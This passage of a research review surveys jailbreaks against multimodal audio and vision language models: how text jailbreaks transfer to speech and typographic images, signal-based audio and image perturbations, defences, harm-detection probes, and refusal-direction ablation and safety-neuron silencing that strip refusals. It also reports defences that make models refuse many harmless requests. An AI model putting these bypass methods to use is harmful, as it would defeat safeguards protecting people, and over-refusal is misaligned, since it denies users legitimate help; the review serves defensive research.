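The estimates of δ are a bigger concern. Chen and colleagues compressed the activations to 15 dimensions and used a linear classifier, and both steps can hide differences between speech and text. The true divergence for PAP may therefore be well above 0.02, which would allow a wider gap. The software also kept the classifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1, which caps the estimate. The four large values may partly reflect this cap, since they are so similar.

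The divergence is also a poor predictor of the gap's size. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lose almost the same amount of effectiveness in speech, although their estimated divergences are 0.22 and 3.33. A developer can use a low divergence as a warning that text jailbreaks will probably work in speech, but shouldn't take a high one as a sign of safety.

### Why some spoken jailbreaks fail

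ReNeLLM's prompts depend on formatting such as brackets, comment marks and line breaks. Speech software may skip these or read them out as words, which slightly changes the request. Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-audio, the most capable of the five models, handled the spoken versions better, with scores of 0.74 and 0.69.

InteractiveOmni's answers scored low for harmfulness on spoken prompts from all three methods, but not because it refused more. Only 4% of its answers to spoken PAP prompts contained a standard refusal phrase, yet their average score was 0.35. Similarly, across the five models, the share of answers to ReNeLLM prompts with a refusal phrase rose only from 1% in text to 6% in speech, while the average score fell from 0.71 to 0.45. The most likely explanation is that the models tried to help but misunderstood the request or answered vaguely.

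If models get better at understanding speech, spoken jailbreaks could therefore become as harmful as typed ones. Chen and colleagues call this the alignment curse, where "alignment" means how closely a model's text and audio representations match.

Jailbreaks transfer between text and speech if the two produce similar activations, but they can also transfer when the activations differ. Suppose speech shifts every activation by the same amount in a direction that doesn't affect refusal. A classifier could then separate speech from text perfectly, and the divergence between their activations would be large, but the model would answer the same requests in both modalities. A large divergence therefore doesn't show that the model has separate refusal mechanisms for text and speech.

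A text jailbreak that also works when spoken or shown doesn't prove that the model uses the same safety mechanism for both inputs. Two separate mechanisms could both fail against persuasion, especially if developers trained both mainly on blunt requests. Causal tests, such as Foo and Lee's use of a text-derived direction on speech, are better at distinguishing shared from separate mechanisms because they change the model's activations directly.

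### Refusals should transfer too

The theorem applies to any set of outputs, so it covers refusals and safe answers as well. If the probability of an unsafe answer to typed prompts is at most ε, then:

p_audio ≤ ε + √(δ/2)

If a developer trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on text until typed PAP prompts produced unsafe answers only 10% of the time, spoken PAP prompts would produce them at most 20% of the time, given a δ of 0.02. For AutoDAN-Turbo, with a δ of 0.22, the same 10% rate in text would only guarantee a spoken rate below 43%. The developer would need to measure δ again after training, because the training could push text and speech activations apart.

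Chen and colleagues didn't test a defence in this way, but they found that the divergence can be below 2 for plain requests, which the models rarely answered harmfully in either modality. They also note that a signal-based attack could deliberately separate the speech activations from the text ones, and the guarantee would then fail.

### More audio models and more kinds of jailbreak

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 audio models with 246 harmful requests and eight attacks. They designed four of the attacks as text and then converted them to speech. The table gives average attack success rates.

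| Type of request | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 86.3% | 90.4% |
| Nested fiction | 36.8% | 21.8% |
| Role-play template | 33.2% | 22.8% |
| Preceded by examples of harmful answers | 15.6% | 42.3% |

PAP again transfers best, but its success rates make the modalities look more similar than they are. Peng and colleagues wrote 40 persuasive versions of each request and counted a success if any worked. If the attempts were independent, a 5% chance of success per attempt would give an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 worked, so this way of counting pushes the rates for both modalities towards 100%.

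The same wording can also be more dangerous in speech than in text. Prompts that open with examples of harmful answers never succeeded as text against LLaMA-Omni, Freeze-Omni or Gemini 2.0 Flash, but as speech they succeeded in 93%, 98% and 66% of cases, respectively. A developer who tested these jailbreaks only in text would have missed the weakness.

The effect of speech on plain requests also depends on the model. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones, while Qwen2-Audio did so for 6.9% and 7.3%. Both models use a continuous audio encoder, so the general type of encoder can't explain the difference. Peng and colleagues favour designs that convert sound into discrete tokens, partly because GLM-4-Voice, which uses them, had nearly equal rates of 18.7% and 19.5%. However, Spirit LM also uses discrete tokens, and its rate fell from 56.1% for typed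 requests to 27.2% for spoken ones, a drop they attribute to its poor understanding of audio.

The strongest attack in the benchmark, AdvWave, succeeded 96.2% of the time. Peng and colleagues class it as an audio attack, but the version behind this figure is meaning-based. A language model repeatedly rewrote the request, and speech software read it out. The researchers also ran a version that uses the target's parameters to optimise the audio itself. It did worse on all three models they tried. On Qwen2-Audio, for example, it succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the meaning-based version.

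*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) concludes that audio jailbreaks exploit weaknesses specific to sound and are not just text attacks read aloud. It bases this partly on studies in which changes in speed, pitch, emotion or accent raised success rates. The conclusion fits those attacks but is too broad for audio jailbreaks in general, because rewritten text read aloud did best in JALMBench and spoken PAP did best on average in Chen and colleagues' tests.

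### Jailbreaks shown as pictures of words

Text jailbreaks transfer less reliably to typographic images. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 jailbreak prompts as text and as images, with the providers' external filters switched off. The prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 35.6% of the time as text and at most 7.7% of the time as images, whatever the font size. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 46.6% and 21.6%. Mistral Large 3 was vulnerable to both, at 85.0% and 75.5%, and the rates for the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B hardly differed, at 48.9% and 48.2%.

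Whether a jailbreak still works as an image also depends on the kind of jailbreak. TAP prompts are natural-sounding requests that a language model has refined. GCG prompts include strings of odd characters chosen by an optimiser, which makes them the closest thing in text to a signal-based attack. Both kinds worked on GPT-4o more than 70% of the time as text. As images, TAP prompts worked 38.4% of the time and GCG prompts 4.9%. GCG may fail as an image because a vision encoder doesn't pass on the exact tokens that the optimiser selected. But on Qwen3-VL-4B, GCG prompts worked equally well in both forms, perhaps because that model would have answered many of the requests without the odd characters.

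Balakrishnan and colleagues also found evidence that jailbreaks transfer better from text to images when the image is closer to its original text. They measured this distance with two embedding models, which convert text and images into comparable vectors. Across font sizes, closer images succeeded more often in all four models tested, with correlations between distance and success rate of −0.71 to −0.93. Legibility could explain much of this, since tiny print is both far from the text in the embedding and hard for the model to read. The relationship also did not hold across different kinds of jailbreak. On GPT-4o, the prompts whose images were closest to the text never succeeded as images, while TAP's were further away and succeeded most often.

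### Attacks in the sound wave and the pixels

Signal-based attacks have no text version to transfer. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a small perturbation to recordings of 520 harmful requests. Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 76.7%, although the spoken words stayed the same and a transcript would contain only the plain request.

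The attack is fragile in some ways. When the researchers removed the highest of eight frequency bands from the perturbation, the attack's success rate fell to 5.4%. A defender couldn't simply do the same, because the researchers knew exactly which part of the sound was the perturbation, while a defender receives it already mixed with the speech.

Testing a signal-based attack on other models gives some indication of where it acts. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They optimised images to make a model answer harmful requests. The images always worked on the models they were optimised against but almost never on others, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, or when the researchers had optimised the image against eight models at once.

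The exceptions were near-identical models. An image optimised against a model that differed from the target only in having less training data raised the target's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was optimised against. An image optimised against eight models closely related to the target usually transferred well.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. They distinguish changes to the data that models have in common, such as the words of a prompt, from changes to a model's own internal representation. In their simplest example, a network computes:

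output = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal representation of input x and w is a fixed vector. A second network computes exactly the same outputs but rotates the internal representation and adjusts w to match. Any change to x affects both networks identically. A vector v added to the representation changes the first network's output by w · v, but in the second network v points in a different direction relative to the adjusted w. For the most effective v and a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the transferred effect, as a share of the original, is about:

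√(2/(πH))

With 4,096 dimensions, this is 1.2%. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the figure illustrates the idea but doesn't predict results for actual models.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like a change to the representation, because each model's projector converts images into vectors differently. Their experiments support this. Text jailbreaks optimised on two vision-language models succeeded on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests to other models, depending on the model. Image jailbreaks also transferred when the researchers bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. The projectors therefore seem to account for much of the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer, and the language models seem to have more in common.

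Developers should not rely on this failure for protection. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since demonstrated image jailbreaks that work on models they were not optimised against.

Audio perturbations are also mostly specific to one model. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process text, sound and video, found that perturbations aimed at one audio encoder did not transfer to other architectures. *GRM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for jailbreaks, except that perturbations made for Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded about 70% of the time on two other models, though they made the speech harder to recognise.

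None of this shows that refusal works separately in each modality. A perturbation that exploits a single audio encoder could still work by pushing activations across a refusal threshold that text and speech share.

### Which attacks need a shared defence?

Meaning-based jailbreaks are the best case for a shared defence. A developer can train the backbone to refuse persuasive or fictional versions of harmful requests in text, then check how much of the improvement carries over to speech and images. This check is necessary because transfer is uneven, and the results for LLaMA-Omni and InteractiveOmni go in opposite directions.

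Training on text examples can't teach a model to resist perturbations that exist only in images or audio. Many of these attacks exploit a particular encoder or projector, so modality-specific defences, such as cleaning the signal or training the encoder on perturbed inputs, are a better fit. Developers may need to repeat this work whenever they replace the encoder.

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) compared two defences on ten open audio models. One was VoiceShield, an audio filter that checks requests before they reach the model, and the other was a written instruction telling the model to be cautious. They tested five kinds of attack: jailbreaks stated directly, jailbreaks told as stories, harmful requests hidden among harmless material, requests in varied voices and languages, and recordings with ordinary audio processing such as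 added noise. For the last two, they counted an attack as successful if any of several versions worked. The table gives average attack success rates and the share of harmless requests that the models refused.

| Defence | Direct | Story | Hidden | Voice and language | Audio processing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 37.6% | 16.5% | 45.8% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
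| VoiceShield | 0.4% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 30.7% |
| Cautious instruction | 7.3% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield is an audio defence, but it worked best against jailbreaks stated directly and did little against hidden requests or those in varied voices and languages. A defence for one modality may therefore not address that modality's specific weaknesses. The cautious instruction reduced every kind of attack, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. The uniform correction in the worked example has the same drawback.

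Filtering the model's answers is another shared defence. In JALMBench, Llama Guard checked the models' written answers and cut the success rate of plain spoken requests from 21.5% to 0.4%. It reduced the success rate of spoken PAP only from 90.4% to 82.1%, and that of AdvWave's rewritten requests from 96.2% to 81.0%. Peng and colleagues allowed many attempts at each of these jailbreaks, so the filter had to catch every harmful answer to prevent a success. A developer could make such attacks harder by setting a single limit on repeated attempts across all modalities, so that an attacker who has used up the typed attempts can't continue by voice.

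## Can harmful intent be read from the model's internal state in every modality?

Researchers can often read harmful intent from the activations of open multimodal models, even when the model goes on to answer the request. The evidence is strongest for typed requests with an image attached, weaker for speech, and weakest for harm that only a picture shows. Failing to recognise harm and failing to act on it need different repairs. A model that doesn't recognise harm in speech may need a better encoder or more spoken examples, but if it recognises the harm and answers anyway, strengthening the link between recognition and refusal might be enough.

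### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the activation x at the last input position in one layer. They then fit a vector w and a constant c so that

P(harmful) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w · x + c)))

is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. After testing the probe on requests it was not trained on, they repeat the process at other layers to find where the difference becomes readable.

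The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank harmful inputs above harmless ones, so it can't show whether the threshold is in the wrong place. In the worked example, an offset put harmful images at −1 and harmless ones at −4 on the refusal axis. The AUROC for images alone is 1, yet the model answers all of them. A modality offset would therefore produce a high AUROC alongside few refusals. The offset lowers the AUROC only when we pool text and images, because harmful images then tie with harmless text at −1, and the AUROC falls to 0.875.

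### A readable signal may not be used

A probe can find information that the rest of the model ignores. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that both rise with harm, but the later layers use only the first. A probe could read harm equally well from the second, even though changing that coordinate would not affect the answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could read harm almost perfectly at layer 8, but ablating the harm direction there had about 1/70 of the effect it had at layer 16.

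A probe can also detect a feature that merely accompanies harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on text models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Accuracy was above 98% on test requests from the same datasets as the training requests, but it often collapsed on other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B caught only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

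The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes had correctly classified at least 98.6% of the originals, but they correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions of two datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased.

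Some of the collapse on new datasets may come from a misplaced threshold, since accuracy depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that probes kept a similar AUROC on later versions of a model, but that a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

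### Audio jailbreaks that succeed

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether audio jailbreaks succeed because the model misses the harm or because it fails to act on it. They trained a probe at every layer of six audio models to distinguish harmless clips from harmful ones that the models had answered unsafely. To measure the tendency to refuse, they used the model's output layer to turn each layer's activation into word probabilities, then added up the probabilities of words that begin a refusal.

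Harm became more readable in the middle and deep layers, while the tendency to refuse stayed near zero even in the late layers. That low tendency is partly due to selection, because the researchers included only harmful clips that the model had answered. The high readability is also uncertain, because the jailbreak and harmless clips came from different datasets and some of the jailbreaks had several speakers or altered sound. A probe could therefore be partly detecting the type of recording rather than harm.

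The defence that Liao and colleagues built on this signal is better evidence. A small network at a middle layer, called the gate, gives each input a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, adapters in the later layers change the activation:

x′ = x + α · g · B(A(x))

A and B are small trained matrices, and α sets the strength. Across the six models, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. When the researchers left the tested benchmark out of training, the rate still fell to 2.6%, so the gate had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

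The gate also reduced refusals of harmless requests. In Qwen2-Audio, running the adapters on every input raised the refusal rate for harmless spoken requests by 21.9 percentage points. With the gate, the rate rose by 5.3 points and protection was similar. These requests contain harmful-sounding words, so the middle-layer signal must reflect more than vocabulary. The signal is still imperfect, since the over-refusal rate in Gemma 4 E4B roughly doubled from 10.8%.

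### Harmful requests with an image attached

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found that jailbroken requests produce different activations from harmless ones. They paired openly harmful typed requests with images and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. Of the two directions along which LLaVA's activations varied most, the first separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. A three-way probe distinguished harmless, refused and jailbroken requests almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality.

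To test whether this difference affects behaviour, Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction d, which points from the average refused request to the average jailbroken one. The image's effect along it is:

s = (x with image − x without image) · d

Pushing refused requests along d in LLaVA turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks. Subtracting the image's effect along d lowered the attack success rate from 77.3% to 12.2% on one dataset with computer-generated pictures, while accuracy on a set of harmless science questions stayed at 64.0%. Therefore d influences refusal, but the experiment did not test the separate direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless inputs, so it is unclear whether the model uses that direction.

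These results seem to conflict with those of Zou and colleagues, who found that images move activations towards the side the model treats as safe. Wei and colleagues point out that the earlier work mostly used requests that put the harmful words in the image instead of the text. Both findings could be right, because in the newer experiments the harm was still in the typed text, so a model could recognise it without understanding the image.

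Some evidence suggests that the wording matters more than the picture. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired the same unsafe image with harmful and innocent-sounding wordings of the same intent. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two versions were close on an axis for meaning, but the harmful wording was much further towards refusal.

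Models can nevertheless describe visual harm when asked. In *V-DEAL* (2026), a study of video safety, six models gave an at least partly correct description of a video's harmful intent in 1,619 of 1,800 responses. Most failures are therefore unlikely to happen because the models can't perceive what is in the video. But this result doesn't show that they work out the intent when the user asks about something else.

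### Later and weaker safety signals

Images may also make safety signals appear later. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *HiddenDetect* without training a probe. They converted each layer's activation into scores for every word in the vocabulary, then calculated the cosine similarity between these scores and a list of 20 words and word fragments, such as "illegal", "warning" and "sorry".

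The signal was weaker and peaked later for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and peaked later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak was late. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model needs extra layers to combine the image with the text, which weakens the early safety response. However, direct requests with a matching image still produced a strong signal throughout the network. An image alone therefore doesn't delay the signal much, and the indirect wording of the jailbreaks probably matters more.

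The signal was also less accurate for typographic images than for text. The table gives the AUROC for detecting jailbreaks from the same collection in both forms.

| Model | Text | Typographic image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.976 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.866 | 0.764 |

The harmless inputs differed between the two columns, which could explain some of the gap. A further test with the same harmless inputs for both gave scores of 0.925 and 0.830, so most of the gap remained.

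The delay is harder to interpret because the word list includes both words that suggest recognition, such as "illegal", and words that suggest refusal, such as "sorry". *Reading Scene States* (2026), which adapts the method, treats the score as a mixture of the two, not as a probability of refusal. A late peak could mean late recognition, a late decision to refuse, or both.

### False claims about films

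The gap between what a model encodes and what it does also appears in tasks unrelated to harm. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked omni-models multiple-choice questions about 500 film clips. Half the questions contained one false detail, such as the wrong shirt colour or kind of music. For these, the correct answer was the option stating that the visual or audio detail was wrong.

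The researchers trained probes to tell false premises from true ones. Some false premises could be identified from the wording alone, since a classifier that saw only the text of the question was right 73.4% of the time for vision and 71.4% for audio. The researchers therefore removed from the activations whatever the text could predict and trained the probes again. The table compares the accuracy of these probes with how often the model rejected the false premise.

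| Model | Probe, vision | Probe, audio | Rejected, vision | Rejected, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 79.0% | 67.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.7% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 78.7% | 69.5% | 9.0% | 6.6% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 80.7% | 65.8% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 79.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% | 23.6% |

The models clearly encode some of the visual mismatches that they fail to report, but there is little evidence that they do so for audio. The data had two true premises for every false one, so always guessing "true" would be right 67% of the time. Unless the accuracies correct for this imbalance, the audio probes did no better than that guess. The audio details were also more abstract, which may have made them harder to check.

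Nguyen and colleagues then used a probe's output to raise the scores of the two "incorrect" options. Across eight open models, correct rejections rose from about 11% to 54%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 65% to 52%. The signal is therefore useful, but the improvement came from an added classifier, so it doesn't show whether the model's own later layers can use the signal.

Qwen3-Omni rejected far more false premises than the other open models, but it also rejected many true ones. The proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same problem. It rejected 94.0% of false visual details and 48.6% of false audio details, but answered only about half of the ordinary questions correctly.

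### Predicting a disagreement and causing one

A model's activations can reveal that it will answer differently in two modalities without revealing why. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma 4 E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 the same multiple-choice questions with either a sound or an image as evidence. Using probes, they found three directions in the activations that carried the model's chosen answer and two others that predicted whether its answers to the sound and image versions would differ.

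Pushing activations along the answer directions changed 83% to 100% of answers at the greatest strength. Equivalent pushes along the disagreement directions had no more effect than random ones. On questions where the two versions agreed, pushing only one version along the answer directions made them disagree in 77% to 100% of cases, while pushing both did so in 5% to 25%. A developer who corrected the directions that best predict a failure could therefore change nothing.

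Cho and Park also tested whether a fixed offset between modalities explained the disagreements. Both sets of directions were nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates sound from images, so an average shift between modalities would barely change the answer. Removing the average offset also left the disagreement probe's accuracy almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence. Subtracting the same vector from every item cannot change what the probe can learn, because its constant term absorbs the difference.

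These findings are evidence against a large offset in this kind of question, but they may not apply to refusal. The experiment included no harmful requests, and a shift that favours none of the four answers could still move a request across the refusal threshold.

### One harm classifier for languages and modalities?

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built harm classifiers on layers where different forms of the same content have similar activations. For each layer, they calculated a universality score:

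U = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of non-matching pairs

A matching pair could be an English sentence and its translation, a recording and its transcript, or an image and its caption. The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 in Llama 3.3 70B for languages, at layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B for images, and at layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni 8B for speech. Verma and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the activations from the highest-scoring layer.

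The classifier carried over well between languages. Trained on about half of 73 languages and ciphers, it averaged 81.9% accuracy on the rest, compared with 84.9% across the full set. On harmful requests disguised as computer code, its accuracy was initially close to 50%, but rose to nearly 100% after fewer than five examples. The activations probably already contained the information needed to detect these requests, but the original classifier didn't use it correctly.

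Verma and colleagues did not run an equivalent test between modalities. They used a different model for each of text, images and speech, and trained each classifier on examples in its own modality. Average accuracy was 93.1% for speech and 95.4% for images with typed questions. These results show that the method works in each modality, but not that a single classifier would work in all of them. Most of the test sets also contain only harmful requests, so the accuracies are a poor measure of how often the classifiers flag harmless ones.

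A probe that reads a model's activations can't detect a harmful meaning that the model hasn't decoded. The image classifier detected at least 98.8% of harmful requests in four kinds of disguised typographic image, such as rotated or mirrored text, but only 0.4% when the words were in base64, a way of encoding text as strings of characters.

### From recognition to refusal

The most useful missing experiment is to train a harm probe on text and apply it, unchanged, to speech and images in the same model. An AUROC near 0.5 on speech and images would suggest that the model represents harm separately in each modality. A high AUROC with a decision threshold that no longer fits would suggest that activations are offset between modalities. Chen and colleagues measured how far speech activations diverge from text activations, but their classifier distinguished speech from text, not harmful requests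 from harmless ones.

Even a shared representation of harm would not prove that modalities share a refusal mechanism. A model might recognise harm the same way in every modality but connect that signal to refusal only for text, where it had most of its safety training. Alternatively, the connection might be the same in every modality, but an offset could keep spoken requests below the threshold for refusal. Either would produce the pattern in AEGIS, and only experiments that change the activations can distinguish between these explanations.

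The gap between recognition and refusal also occurs in text-only language models, so it is not by itself a reason to give images or audio more effort. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of language models that can skip layers, a probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as dangerous for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

Further training can also weaken recognition of harmful intent. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports that a probe could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in base vision-language models, but much less well after developers trained the models to control robots. The decline was greatest when the harm was only implied.

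A developer can therefore use probes to choose the type of repair before deciding how much effort each modality needs. The test should compare new harmful requests with new harmless ones of similar wording and sound. If the probe still separates them, steering or a gated adapter has a signal to use. If the probe fails at every layer, the developer should first improve the encoder or add training examples in that modality.

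## Is refusal controlled by one shared mechanism or by several?

Typed and spoken requests appear to share a refusal mechanism in the middle and late layers of the backbone, after separate early processing. Images may share it too, but the evidence is weaker. The evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change a model's activations or silence some of its neurons and measure how often it refuses. Silencing neurons that the model needs for something more general, such as understanding the request, could affect every modality at once, so the most useful tests take a direction or a set of neurons found in one modality and try it on another.

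### Removing a direction from speech models

Foo and Lee's study of audio models includes the clearest test of this kind. They paired 588 harmful requests in 14 categories with harmless prompts on the same subjects. For example, a request to write malware was paired with a prompt about how incident responders contain it. One synthetic voice read everything aloud. For the main test, they computed a direction from ten categories and tested it on the other four, so that the results could not depend on the topics used to compute the direction.

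They measured refusal from the model's scores z for the first token of its answer:

G = log Σ e^z over refusal openers − log Σ e^z over compliance openers

The refusal margin, G, is the logarithm of the odds that an answer starts with a refusal opener, such as "I'm" or "Sorry", rather than a compliance opener, such as "Sure" or "Here". For harmful recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.85, which corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of refusal. Ablating the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10, to −0.25, so the odds slightly favoured compliance.

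Foo and Lee repeated the ablation at other places in the model, one at a time.

| Place in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Audio projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Audio projector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Backbone layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Backbone layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Backbone layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Backbone layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Backbone layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any of these places. The other four models, whose backbones come from three families, also had their largest effects in the backbone and very small effects where audio enters it.

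The audio front end still matters. Replacing the encoder's output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test with 16 recordings, presumably because the model no longer received the request. The projector might also carry information about harm in a form too complex for 16 directions to capture. The experiment therefore shows which layers refusal depends on, but not where the model detects that a request is harmful.

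The small effect at layer 8 is also hard to interpret, because later layers may compensate for the ablation. Ablating the directions at layers 8 to 15 together reduced the margin by 6.01, but layer 15 has a large effect on its own and could account for much of that reduction.

### Swapping the text and speech directions

Foo and Lee also computed a direction from typed requests, which should fail on speech if text and speech have separate refusal mechanisms. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this text direction reproduced 99% of the speech direction's effect on spoken requests at layer 16. The speech direction reproduced 73% of the text direction's effect on typed requests. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so they overlap heavily but are not identical.

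Shared wording doesn't fully explain this. Foo and Lee paraphrased some of the requests, computed a direction from 541 other pairs and tested it on 47 paraphrased recordings. The direction still had 75% of the effect it had on the original wording.

The model may, however, turn speech into something like an internal transcript and then treat it as text. The test can't rule this out because every recording was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt. If so, a developer could still rely on text-based corrections for harmful words. But the result gives little evidence about requests that become risky because of the speaker's voice, such as the child's questions in VoxSafeBench.

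A bigger problem is that the harmless prompts came from templates while the harmful ones were ordinary commands, so the direction partly reflects how a prompt is phrased. When the researchers recomputed it with naturally written harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. The effect at layer 8 was only −0.03, so the layers still differed. But directions that only separated one group of harmless prompts from another changed the margin by up to 1.89, although their average effect was 0.47. The evidence that refusal depends on the backbone's middle and late layers is therefore stronger than the evidence that this direction represents harm.

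### A lower margin does not always mean a harmful answer

Ablation changed the written answers much more in some models than in others. The last column of the table gives the share of refusals that ablation turned into harmful answers.

| Model | Refused before | Margin before | Change in margin | Became harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
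| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The starting margin may explain part of the difference. After subtracting the change, Ultravox has a margin of about 5.4 and DeSTA2.5 about 2.2, so refusal is still more likely for both, while the margins for Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral fall below zero. This calculation is rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. Audio Flamingo 3 is also hard to compare with the others because Foo and Lee tested its direction on the same 41 refused prompts they used to compute it.

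A developer who monitors only this direction could miss refusals that depend on something else, as they may in DeSTA2.5. The most direct evidence for a shared mechanism also comes from a single model, because Foo and Lee swapped text and speech directions only in Qwen2.5-Omni.

D'Incà and colleagues used refusal directions derived from text prompts to steer Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B, one layer at a time, while the models captioned safe and unsafe pictures. In most layers, steering made the models refuse the unsafe pictures more often than the safe ones. Some layers were far less selective, and steering at layer 10 of Gemma 3 made it refuse 96.4% of safe inputs. The text direction therefore affects how these models treat images, but applying it at the same strength in every layer would be a poor defence.

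### Searching for shared safety neurons

A direction combines thousands of coordinates, so it doesn't reveal which parts of the network produce a refusal. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, looked for individual neurons that matter for safety in text, images and audio. A neuron here is one unit in the small network that each layer applies to every position. They studied three omni-models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, VITA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o 2.6, and scored each neuron by how much it contributes to its layer's output:

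importance = size of average activation × length of the neuron's output vector

For each modality, Yu and colleagues ran 472 harmful requests from Omni-SafetyBench and 1,000 harmless inputs. They kept the top 3% of neurons in each layer for the harmful requests, then removed any that were also in the top 3% for the harmless inputs. This gave one set of safety neurons for text, one for text with images and one for text with audio. They call the neurons that appear in all three sets modality-universal safety neurons. Most of these are in the middle and late layers, roughly where Foo and Lee found their largest effects.

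The researchers first silenced each modality's whole set and measured the attack success rate on that modality.

| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni, before and after | VITA-1.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.8%, 28.8% | 10.0%, 58.4% |
| Text with audio | 23.2%, 49.0% | 22.0%, 52.6% |
| Text with an image | 29.7%, 59.1% | 33.7%, 51.4% |

Silencing the same number of random neurons changed these rates by less than 4 percentage points. When the researchers silenced only the shared neurons, the average attack success rate over text and three combinations of text with images and audio rose from 29.1% to 45.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA-1.5. Silencing random neurons raised the averages only to 30.4% and 28.3%. Accuracy on ordinary multimodal questions hardly changed, so the models still understood their inputs.

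One benchmark, Lingua-SafetyBench, allows a rough estimate of how much the shared neurons matter for images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, silencing all the image safety neurons raised the attack success rate by 29.4 points, and silencing only the shared ones raised it by 22.4, about three quarters as much. In VITA-1.5, the increases were 17.7 and 16.8 points.

### Does the intersection build in its own conclusion?

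The method is partly circular. An intersection contains only shared neurons by definition, so finding some doesn't show that the neurons outside it are unimportant. Even three independent random sets, each containing 3% of the neurons, would share about 27 neurons in every million. The evidence that the shared neurons matter comes from silencing them, but Yu and colleagues did not silence the neurons that only one or two modalities use.

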